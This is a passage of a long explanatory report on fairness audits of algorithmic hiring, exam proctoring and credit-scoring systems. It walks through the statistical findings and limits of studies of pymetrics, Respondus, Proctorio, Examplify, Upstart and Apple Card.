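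136 positions (17.6%) met both conditions for Black applicants before any correction for the number of tests. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, set to limit false alarms to an expected 5% of the positive results. That left the 82 positions (10.6%). They add that the higher figure may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer without correcting for hundreds of others.

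The correction guards against flagging positions with no real gap, but a position can have a real gap and still satisfy the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model would pass 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants in the long run, a ratio of 0.85. With 200 applicants from each group, there is about a one in four chance that the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 and the gap will be significant before correction. The researchers also compared each group with whichever group happened to do best in that position, which tends to exaggerate gaps. Some of the 82 models may therefore have long-run pass rates that satisfy the rule.

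However, small samples can't explain most of the result. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that if pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications they sent to those positions. The average gap was about 29 percentage points.

The test also misses gaps in small positions. With 30 applicants from each group and a pass rate of about half, a gap has to reach 25 percentage points to be significant. The test detects a given gap more easily in a larger position, which partly explains why the 82 positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. They averaged about 490 such applications each, compared with fewer than 170 for other positions.

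Fortune (2026) opened its report on the study with the finding that more than one in four applications from Black jobseekers went to such positions. That figure measures where people applied, not how many lost a recommendation. The 11,513 missing recommendations are about 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants.

### Why would a model pass before release and fail afterwards?

Wilson and colleagues had identified a likely reason. The bias group consists of people who applied for other jobs in the past, and the applicants for a new job may differ from them. A model could pass similar shares of Black and white players in the bias group but unequal shares of Black and white applicants for an analyst job at a particular bank. The auditors could not directly check how well the bias group represented real applicants.

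They also found that racial groups often played the games differently. Depending on the statistical test, between 17.5% and 33.4% of their comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference in some feature of play. A model that relies on those features can therefore produce unequal results even if it never receives an applicant's race.

Pymetrics told the auditors that it rechecks models on real applicants and replaces any that fail. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how many of the 82 positions the company had caught this way. If it replaced a model after a year, applicants rejected during that year would still appear in the data. The code audit and the 2026 study can both be right, because a company can run its release test correctly and still have models that fail with real applicants.

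### Rejected everywhere

An applicant turned down by one employer can usually try another, but if both employers use the same vendor, the second decision may repeat the first. When an applicant gets "do not recommend" for every position they applied to, Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection.

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They calculated how often it would happen if each position kept its own pass rate but its decisions were independent of the others. For an applicant to k positions with pass rates s₁ to sₖ, the chance of failing them all is then:

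(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If two employers each reject half of the same group of applicants, a quarter of the group would be rejected twice when the employers decide independently, and half when they use the same model.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. If the decisions were independent, the average pass rate of 58.2% would lead to about 3% failing at all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, failed at all ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than independent decisions would produce.

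In a few cases the cause was a shared model. Different companies shared 42 models, and someone who applied to two companies using the same model would get the same score twice. More often, the models differed but used the same stored record of play, so someone who played badly because of a headache could have those results count against them for most of a year.

The excess over the baseline does not prove that relying on one vendor causes the problem, because separate employers can also agree about who is suitable. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and pass any given employer's assessment 80% of the time, while the other half pass 20% of the time. Two employers who assess everyone separately will each pass half of the applicants, but 34% will fail both assessments, rather than the 25% the baseline predicts.

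Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. For comparison, they used the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections matched the baseline. But those applicants were invented, with qualifications meant to make them equally appealing, so there was little lasting difference in ability for employers to agree about. A better comparison would follow the same real people through assessments by several vendors.

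### Running the models again

A vendor can run an old model on stored gameplay records from thousands of people who never applied for the job, whereas a recruiter can't go back and assess them. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score each of them with 495 models. Because the company had changed its systems over the years, it could produce results for only 939 of the applicants.

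None of the 939 people failed every model. The person with the fewest recommendations still got them from 52 models, or about 11%. This suggests that people who failed everywhere they applied might have succeeded elsewhere.

But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also tried a narrower test. For each person, they took the models that person had faced and added any model that shared at least one real applicant with them. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. When they drew models at random from each person's set, it took 25 to bring the chance of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

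The figure of 25 is approximate, since 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. It is also calculated as if people applied at random within their set, whereas real applicants choose jobs that suit them. A recommendation only means that a recruiter will see the application, and the recruiter may still reject it.

### What the records leave out

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, because some declined to answer and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, since they missed affected applicants and had to leave out positions with too little data. That is probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the applicants and employers who provided the information differed from the rest. Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that it had studied four clients and found consistent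 response rates across demographic groups. This is some reassurance about applicants, but not about differences between employers that let pymetrics ask and those that did not.

None of the four studies tested whether the scores predict job performance among applicants. Pymetrics' own analysis came closest. The company trained each model on 80% of an employer's successful staff and checked whether the model recognised the other 20%. A model could do well on this test by learning what kind of person already works there, even if it couldn't tell good future employees from bad ones. Pymetrics also showed Wilson and colleagues a confidential presentation on studies validating the games, and they urged the company to publish the results.

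Validity also matters in law, because an employer may defend a test that has an adverse impact by showing that it measures something the job requires. The 82 positions are therefore grounds for investigation, but do not by themselves show that anyone broke the law. Some of the jobs were also outside the United States. Only about 35% of the applicants who gave a country lived in the United States, and the most common city was London.

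The records end in December 2022, four months after the acquisition, and Harver may have changed the models since. A co-author of the study told Marketplace that the company tries to eliminate bias but that "they still end up with racial bias in the algorithm". Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for comment, and neither pymetrics nor Harver appears to have published a reply. Harver's website still hosts a paper in which pymetrics (2023) says it "proactively" removes bias from each of its algorithms. The code audit supports this account of what the company does before release, but the 2026 study shows that the procedure did not always work.

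### When the employer's side can't see the model either

Bommasani and colleagues could trace each rejection to a particular model because the vendor had supplied the scores. This is much harder when the records come only from the deployer, as in Galdón-Clavell's (2026) audit, *Applied and Filtered*. It studied Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The agency's analysts search the commercial platform TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and draw up a shortlist. An EU research project funded the audit and limited it to bias and fairness.

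The agency provided about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. But TalentClue did not disclose how its software matched and ranked people, or whether it had tested the software for bias, so neither the auditors nor the agency that relied on it could find out.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women were less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time jobs (9.0% versus 11.9%, an impact ratio of 0.76) and for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 (a ratio of 0.79). There was no such gap for part-time or lower-paid jobs.

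Galdón-Clavell's evidence that overall equality hid unequal parts here too is less direct than the evidence for pymetrics, because the equal figures describe hiring and the unequal ones describe shortlisting, an earlier stage. In 2017 the overall shortlisting gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points, so an auditor who looked at shortlists that year would have seen it without analyzing each job separately. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points. The same person could also appear in many records, which makes the significance tests look stronger than they are.

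Some of the results for smaller groups are weak. The agency sent none of the 285 records for non-binary candidates to employers. However, it sent only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' records, and at that rate 285 records would produce one or two referrals, so zero could easily be chance. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

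The auditors could not determine whether the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the shortlisting gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did so, which search terms they used or which candidates the searches left out. If the agency had saved each search and its results, the auditors could have compared the candidates the platform returned with those the analysts chose, even without seeing the vendor's code.

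## What have audits of exam proctoring software found?

The Barcelona agency kept too few records for auditors to explain its shortlists, but universities that use proctoring software often have much more data. Instructors get a report on each exam with the flags, a score and the recording, and the university already has records of each student's race and sex. Researchers at the university can combine these without the vendor's help. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers did this at the University of Louisville for Respondus Monitor, which about 1,500 colleges and universities use.

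### Flags at Louisville

Respondus Monitor uses face detection, which checks whether a face is visible but not whose face it is. It adds a flag when, for example, it can't find a face for a while or the internet connection drops. It calculates a priority score of low, medium or high from the flags and lists high-priority recordings first in the instructor's report.

Yoder-Himes and colleagues studied one exam from each of four large science courses in autumn 2020, covering 357 students. They judged skin tone from the photograph each student took before starting. One researcher rated everyone on a six-point scale, and a second rated 40 of the photographs as a check. Their ratings matched only 47% of the time but were within one point of each other 97.5% of the time. The team therefore merged the six points into three groups. This probably removed much of the disagreement, because most disagreements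 involved the two middle points, which the team combined.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

"Missing from frame" flags account for about four-fifths of the gap between the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups, which suggests that face detection mattered much more than poor internet connections. The significance tests compared students' ranks instead of their averages, so outliers can't explain the result, though they can distort the averages (one student had 57 flags). The tests did not adjust for the course. If one course's exam produced more flags and more of its students had darker skin, part of the gap would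 reflect the exam.

Most students (82%) got a low priority score, but darker-skinned students were significantly more likely to get a medium or high one. When the researchers compared students by race, only the difference between Black and white students was significant.

Men and women had similar results on almost every measure, but women with darker skin got 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that darker-skinned women faced the greatest bias, much more than darker-skinned men. The comparison with darker-skinned men is less certain because it involves 24 women and 17 men, and the software detected their faces for similar shares of the exam (78% and 81%). Darker-skinned men mostly did not differ significantly from other students, but with only 17 of them, the study could easily have missed a real gap.

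### What the recordings showed

The higher number of flags would be correct if darker-skinned students had cheated or left the frame more often. To check, the researchers watched all the recordings the university still had, which covered 298 students. They saw signs of possible cheating by 12 students, none of them Black. Eight of the 12 had low priority scores, so an instructor who reviewed only the medium and high scores would have missed them. Of the 65 students in the full group with medium or high scores, only four showed signs of cheating in the remaining recordings.

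The groups did not differ significantly in how many students left the frame or covered part of their face. But the researchers noted only whether a student did this at any point, so someone who looked down once counted the same as someone who did so 50 times. They also did not match individual flags to what the student was doing at that moment. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the flags were wrong.

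Lighting may explain part of the gap. Students with darker and medium skin were more often lit from behind or from the side, which makes a face harder to detect. But the difference was small, and across all students, lighting direction was not significantly related to flags.

### Respondus's own test

*Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring* (Klum and Smetters, 2022), the vendor's own study, reached a more favourable result. It tested the software on Casual Conversations, Meta's public collection of 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants answering questions. The software failed to find a face for a significant time in 126 cases. Respondus staff excluded cases in which the person was missing or the video was too blurred, which left 92 false positives, or about one in 500 videos. When the company repeated the test with its 2025 models, the number fell to 18, and its update to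 the paper describes fairness as a minor issue.

| | Louisville | Respondus |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Every flag, right or wrong | Missing-face flags that company staff judged wrong |
| Denominator | One student's exam | One video |
| People recorded | Students taking real exams | Paid participants answering questions |
| Software version | Autumn 2020 | 2022 and 2025 |

Both sets of figures can be correct. The software has much more time to make mistakes during an exam than during a short video. If the videos last a minute on average, 92 errors amount to one every eight hours, or about 0.12 in a one-hour exam. Lighter-skinned students at Louisville averaged 0.83 "missing from frame" flags and darker-skinned students 4.79. Both averages are well above 0.12, so length alone can't account for the difference. Some Louisville students presumably did leave the frame and were flagged correctly.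 Students also rest their heads on their hands during exams, and Klum and Smetters acknowledge that this does not happen in the Meta videos. The software may also have improved after 2020.

A low error rate can also coexist with a large disparity between groups. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 videos of one group and 5 in every 1,000 of another, both rates would be low, but one would be five times the other. The company's 2022 test found that the software made significantly more errors for people with the darkest skin tone than for others, both in dark videos and in all videos combined. It found no such difference in normal lighting.

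Klum and Smetters conclude that the effect disappears once they control for lighting. That helps identify the cause, but students take exams in whatever rooms they have. If a dim room causes more errors for dark faces than for light ones, comparing well-lit videos leaves out the situation in which darker-skinned students are at a disadvantage.

The 2025 test can't show whether the disparity remains. If people with the darkest skin appeared in a fifth of the videos and were twice as likely as others to trigger an error, they would account for about 6 of the 18 errors. But they would account for 6 or more about 13% of the time by chance, even if error rates were equal. The company also says that 18 errors are too few to compare groups. Its update is therefore good evidence of fewer errors on these videos, but not of equal treatment.

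Respondus also tests its software on real exam recordings and reports no significant differences by skin tone once it controls for poor conditions, but it says privacy prevents it from sharing the recordings. A university could settle the question with its own recordings. Reviewers who couldn't see the software's flags would mark when each student's face was visible, and the researchers would then count false flags per hour for each skin tone, in good and bad lighting. They would also need to count the absences the software missed, since a program that never flagged anyone would have no false flags.

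### Six students told to cheat

Recordings of real exams rarely show who cheated, so Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) at the University of Twente in the Netherlands assigned students roles for their study, *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. They paid 30 computer science students to take a test that did not count towards their degree. They told six to cheat, five to behave honestly but act nervously, and 19 to take the test as usual.

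Proctorio, another widely used product, gives each student a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and by default treats 60 or above as high. None of the 30 students, six of whom cheated, reached 60 on the default settings, so the software flagged no one.

A university could instead review the students with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. The researchers cite advice from Eindhoven University of Technology to check the top 20%. Only one of the six cheating students ranked that high on the default settings. A random ordering would have put 1.2 of them there on average. Even when the researchers adjusted the settings knowing who had cheated, they could not get three of the six into the top 20%.

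Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's detection rate is "very close to zero", but six students are too few to establish that. If the software catches each cheating student with probability p, and the six cases are independent, the chance of missing all six is (1 − p)⁶. The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.46

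The result is therefore compatible with a detection rate of up to about 46%. To bring this limit below 10%, the researchers would have needed 36 cheating students, with none detected. By the same calculation, the finding that none of the 24 honest students were flagged is also compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14%, or 140 false alarms per 1,000 honest students.

The participants were also unusual. Computer science students may be better than others at evading software, and the six could discuss their plans with one another. They had nothing to lose, so they may have looked calmer than students cheating in a real exam. Proctorio might do better with ordinary students. A more recent medical education paper, *Computer Testing, Formative or Summative, and Proctoring*, still cites the experiment as evidence that the software has very low sensitivity, although it mentions the technical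 setting.

Human reviewers caught one of the six and wrongly suspected one honest student. They did not know who had cheated, but they could see Proctorio's results. They only spot-checked recordings with a suspicion level of 20 or lower, so a low score also made them less likely to notice cheating. Their low detection rate is a reason for caution about the Louisville study, where the researchers measured cheating only by watching the recordings themselves.

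Proctoring could still discourage cheating that it can't detect, and most of the Twente students thought it would. In one comparison of 648 students in two online courses, average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam proctoring than in earlier terms. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cautions that less cheating, stress, and other changes between terms could all have contributed to the drop.

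### Checking identity

Some products also use face recognition, which compares a student's face with a reference photograph to confirm who is taking the exam. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) tested the model inside Examplify, which US law schools and state bar exams use. The model was publicly available, so they ran it on photographs labeled by race and measured how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person.

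| Photographs | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| LFWA+ (varied everyday conditions) | 23% | 22% | 18% | – | 21% |
| VGGFace2 (from image searches) | 20% | 13% | 14% | – | 11% |

Whether the model failed more often for Black or white people depended on the photographs. It failed more often for white people in the government collection, and clearly more often for Black people in VGGFace2. In LFWA+ the failure rates were almost equal. An auditor who used only one collection could have reached any of these conclusions. Burgess and colleagues attribute the variation to the conditions in which the pictures were taken, but none of the three collections consists of webcam images from exams, so the test can't show which group Examplify fails most often in practice.

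The conditions also affected everyone. In a wider test on four collections, the model failed to match the same person 11.47% of the time on average. Burgess and colleagues describe the initial check as a gatekeeper to the exam, but Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reports that ExamSoft, the vendor, told US senators that students can take the exam even if recognition fails and that a person can verify their identity afterwards.

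Face recognition has improved since then, but Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic gaps persist in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those tests cover recognition algorithms, not proctoring products.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams with Proctorio in 2020–21. She said the software repeatedly reported "face not found" or "room too dark", and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face. When the university rejected her complaint, she took it to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not binding.

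In December 2022 a human rights institute found a student's suspicion of discrimination plausible, citing research on face recognition and darker skin, and gave her university ten weeks to disprove it. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reported that the university had given no figures for how long other students took to log in, and that Proctorio had not published the external study it had commissioned. The student had no access to the software, but her own experience and general research were enough to shift the burden of proof to the university.

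The university then analysed its login records. In October 2023 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that hers had causes such as a poor internet connection and her glasses. According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, she entered 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and the other after two minutes.

Login times are useful evidence of delays, but they may not capture the whole disadvantage. If the lamp helped the software find her face, her times don't show how long she would have needed to log in without it. The Institute also limited its ruling to her case, saying that the judgment "does not rule out" discrimination by Proctorio or similar software in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the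 digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected to this narrow focus and argued that the university's statistical report, written by one of its own professors, did not prove that the software treated people equally.

Pocornie won instead on the university's handling of her complaint, which took seven months. The Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to the campus newspaper Ad Valvas in *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. It did not fault the university for relying during the pandemic on Proctorio's own information about bias. The university apologised and promised to review its complaint procedures and its use of remote testing. Proctorio then ended its contract with the university, and its founder, Olsen, gave the handling of the complaint as the reason in *Our Commitment to Our Principles*.

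A week before the ruling, the Dutch broadcaster RTL had published a test in which Proctorio's face detection did worst on Black faces. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023), Proctorio had refused to show RTL the audit it had commissioned. The company has also sued a critic, Ian Linkletter. It objected that none of the pictures in RTL's test came from a webcam. That objection is fair, but Proctorio could have answered it by publishing an audit that used webcam recordings.

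### What people do with a flag

Vendors often reply that their software only flags recordings and that people make the decision. This protects students only if someone reviews the recordings. In 2021, ProctorU said that only about 10% of teaching staff reviewed the videos of flagged students, and it stopped selling fully automated proctoring. A University of Iowa audit of Proctorio found a similar figure, 14%. The digital rights group EFF, which reported both figures, also described a case in which careful review overturned most flags. Examplify and its reviewers flagged more than 3,000 people in a California bar exam, over a third of those who took it, but the state bar cleared 98% of them and found misconduct by 47.

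No independent audit of a proctoring product appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but Duolingo has tested how its own proctors respond to false alarms. Company researchers attached fake AI alerts about suspicious typing to 170 English tests that had already passed a security review (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025, *When Machines Mislead*). The proctors did not know about the experiment. They had been told to look for independent evidence in the recording, yet they rejected only 50% of the fake alerts.

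The company then told proctors to dismiss an alert if they saw no suspicious behaviour, and repeated the experiment with another 170 tests. The rejection rate rose to 71%. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about Western test takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test takers. In the second, they rejected 87% and 71%, and the difference was no longer significant. For Indian test takers, the rate rose from 40% to 58%, still significantly below the rate for Western test takers. These groups had only 15 to 30 people each, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

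*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), a separate Duolingo study, found that proctors tended to report fewer violations by test takers whose nationality was similar to their own. Decisions based on AI alerts seemed less prone to this than decisions based on human judgement alone, although the researchers call that finding tentative.

The new instructions also made proctors reject more of the real alerts, 13% instead of 9%. Because Duolingo did not know who had cheated, it could not tell whether each rejection spared an honest test taker or let cheating pass.

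## What have audits of credit scoring found?

Lenders have records of which borrowers repaid, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders also cannot invent borrowers as easily as they invent job applicants, because lenders verify identity and check credit history, which an invented person lacks. Lying on a loan application can be a federal crime in the United States. Testers therefore usually stop after getting a price quote, whereas a regulator can order a lender to hand over every application and the data behind each decision.

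Outsiders audited one lender, Upstart, in two ways, first by requesting quotes and later with access to its model and data.

### One borrower, several colleges

Upstart runs an online platform that predicts whether people will repay a loan and sets interest rates on behalf of banks. In 2020 its model considered where applicants had gone to college, as well as their credit history. *Educational Redlining* (2020), by an advocacy group called the Student Borrower Protection Center, describes a test of how much the college mattered. The Center requested quotes for refinancing $30,000 of student debt for a 24-year-old New York analyst who earned $50,000 a year, and changed only his college between requests.

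| College | Annual rate, including fees | Upfront fee | Total repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,287 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and New Mexico State has a large Hispanic enrolment. On a $30,000 loan through Upstart, a Howard graduate would have repaid about $3,500 more than an NYU graduate. The Howard graduate would also have received $729 less, because Upstart deducted a larger fee from the loan. With a three-year loan, the difference in total repayments was only $583.

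This is good evidence that the college affected the price. But Upstart ran a soft credit inquiry (a check that leaves the borrower's score unchanged) for each quote, and the Center did not say whose credit file Upstart checked. If it was the same file every time, the comparison is sound, though it covers only one financial profile.

The test is weaker evidence of a racial pattern. According to KPBS (2020), the Center applied for dozens of loans, but it published Upstart's quotes for only these three colleges. It reported that the other applications gave consistent results. Howard and NYU differ in more than race, and a review from the Office of Senator Warren suggested that Howard's lower average admission test scores explained the higher price quoted for its graduates. Plotting every quote against the share of Black students at each college would have shown whether the pattern held across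 colleges.

Upstart disputed the findings. According to BMCC's *Borrowing costs depend on college status, study finds*, Upstart co-founder Paul Gu said that Howard students were 46% more likely to get a loan through the company's model than from a traditional lender, at rates 18% lower. His figures could be true without contradicting the Center's findings. If a traditional lender charged everyone 24%, and Upstart charged Howard graduates 19.7% and NYU graduates 16%, Howard graduates would pay less than at the traditional lender but still more than NYU graduates because of their college.

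### What the monitor could see

In July 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, told Upstart in a letter that its algorithm probably violated fair-lending law. Upstart denied wrongdoing but agreed to a monitorship. LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) sets out the terms.

Upstart agreed to pay the law firm Relman Colfax and its technical consultants up to $1.75 million to test the model, regardless of what they found. As monitor, Relman Colfax chose the tests and had the final say over its reports, but it could not publish Upstart's specific results on any test. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over fair lending while the agreement lasted. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but if it refused, the groups could do little more than end the agreement and regain their right to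 sue.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes a machine-learning model that predicted each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early. A pricing engine turned those predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart rejected the applicant if the rate exceeded every eligible bank's maximum. As the monitor, Relman Colfax could follow real applications through all three stages and retrain the model with different variables, which nobody requesting quotes could do.

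The audit did not examine Upstart's marketing, test applicants who had failed the banks' own minimum requirements, or measure the effect of changes Upstart had made before the monitorship. Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by average test scores and now grouped them by graduates' income, with an adjustment for lower average incomes at colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. For example, if graduates of those colleges averaged $40,000 and other graduates averaged $50,000, one of them whose graduates averaged $44,000 would count as 10% above average, the same as another college at $55,000.

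Howard, where about 90% of students were Black, would qualify for the adjustment, but New Mexico State, where about 59% were Hispanic, would not. The monitorship therefore never established whether the price gaps that prompted it had closed, although repeating the original quotes would have been an easy way to check.

### A gap in approvals

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders usually don't know an applicant's race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and addresses. It divided uncertain cases between groups. For example, someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted half toward each group.

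This method can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose 100 applicants each have an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white, and 50 actually belong to each group. If the lender approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white applicants, the method gives both groups an approval rate of 50%.

The monitor still found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants, with an impact ratio below 0.90. It used 0.90 as its threshold, rather than the 0.80 common in employment, because lenders can more easily test alternatives to an automated model. No other group it tested fell below 0.90, and gaps in interest rates stayed under its separate threshold for concern. Because of the contract, the public does not know how far below 0.90 the ratio for Black applicants was.

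The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, meaning a variable that predicts repayment largely because it reveals race. Its method could not detect proxies that the model might have formed by combining variables.

The monitor stressed that a gap alone does not prove a violation and that such gaps are common in credit models. Upstart called them "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Upstart also sent its own test results to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, and reported that none of the tests had found unlawful discrimination.

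### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the legal test the monitor applied, a model has an unlawful disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group and either serves no legitimate business need or serves one that a less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet. Predicting repayment is a legitimate business need, so the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

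Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search:

1. Try many combinations of the model's existing variables, looking for some to drop that add to the gap but contribute little to accuracy.
2. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns.
3. Train each candidate model, then measure its prediction error and the gaps between groups.
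4. Reject candidates that predict meaningfully worse, create a significant new gap for another group or become less accurate for one group.

Accuracy has to count because a lender could eliminate the gap by approving everyone, and many of those borrowers would default. But the existing model was already chosen to minimize error, so almost any alternative will look at least slightly worse on that measure. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative.

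The monitor concentrated on two candidates. It measured error in points on a scale that it kept confidential.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

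The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which biases them against any alternative model whose predictions differ. The monitor knew the assumption was false, and its tests suggested that the existing model predicted too many defaults. There was also no repayment data for rejected applicants.

### How much accuracy can a lender give up?

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the underlying model before the analysis was complete. The monitor instead recommended a rule for future searches, and Upstart rejected it.

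The disagreement was about how to compare two models' errors. In this invented example, an auditor tests both models on five sets of borrowers:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| Alternative's error | 84 | 96 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 105 |

The monitor looked at how much the existing model's error varied across the five sets. The standard deviation is 15.8, so the standard error of the average is 15.8 / √5, or about 7. The alternative's average is 5 points worse, which is within that margin, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart compared the models on each set. The alternative does worse every time, by 4 to 6 points, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate and reject it.

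Upstart's comparison is better for testing whether one model is less accurate than another. But with enough data it will detect even a trivial difference, and the legal test is whether the alternative reasonably meets the business need. The monitor argued that Upstart already accepts some uncertainty about performance whenever it releases a model, so a drop in performance within that range should not matter.

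However, the monitor's margin depends partly on how much testing the auditor does. The margin for Upstart's model was 10 points with five test sets and would have been about 5 with 15. Model 2, at 4.8 points, would barely have passed. The number of test sets should not decide how much accuracy a lender can give up, because it does not change how much accuracy the lender needs. The lender and its auditor could instead agree before the search on the largest acceptable loss, in defaults or profit.

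The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy would last. It trained one model like Upstart's and one less discriminatory alternative, mainly on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This supports the monitor's view that small differences in accuracy may not matter in practice. But the monitor chose which variables the alternative would drop using data up to 2021, including the test period, which may have favoured the alternative.

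Upstart and the monitor never agreed. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. Upstart also developed its own method of reducing gaps, which it planned to use mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. It said this method could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not check the claim. After three years, the monitor had improved Upstart's testing and published an unusually detailed account of how to audit a credit model, but it had not verified any reduction in the gap for Black applicants.

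### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both wives' limits within days.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that can compare people with similar characteristics, and found that men and women with equivalent credit profiles had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through disparate impact.

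The couples who complained had compared spouses whose credit histories often differed. One spouse might hold the mortgage or several credit cards while the other had a single card. At the Department's request, the bank identified the factors behind its decision for each person who had complained to the Department. The Department found none of these factors unlawful, but it criticised the bank for poor customer service and for explaining too little to applicants.

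The Department concluded that similar men and women fared alike, but there could still be a gap like the one the monitor found at Upstart. Suppose a lender approves 90% of people with strong credit files and 30% of those with weak ones, regardless of sex. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have strong files, the lender approves 66 men and 54 women, an impact ratio of 0.82. A regression that adjusts for credit files would show no difference between men and women, but Upstart's monitor would have started looking for a less discriminatory model at that ratio.

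Relman Colfax argues that auditors of fully automated models should not make this adjustment at the start, because doing so assumes that the lender's credit criteria are justified. But the adjustment helps show whether a lender treats similar men and women differently, which was the public allegation against Apple Card.

The Department didn't publish overall approval rates for men and women, regression results or an explanation of how it identified applicants' sex. It also didn't describe any search for a less discriminatory model. Because the Department had access to records, its finding is much stronger evidence than a few couples' experiences, but outsiders can't check the analysis.

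### Donated credit records

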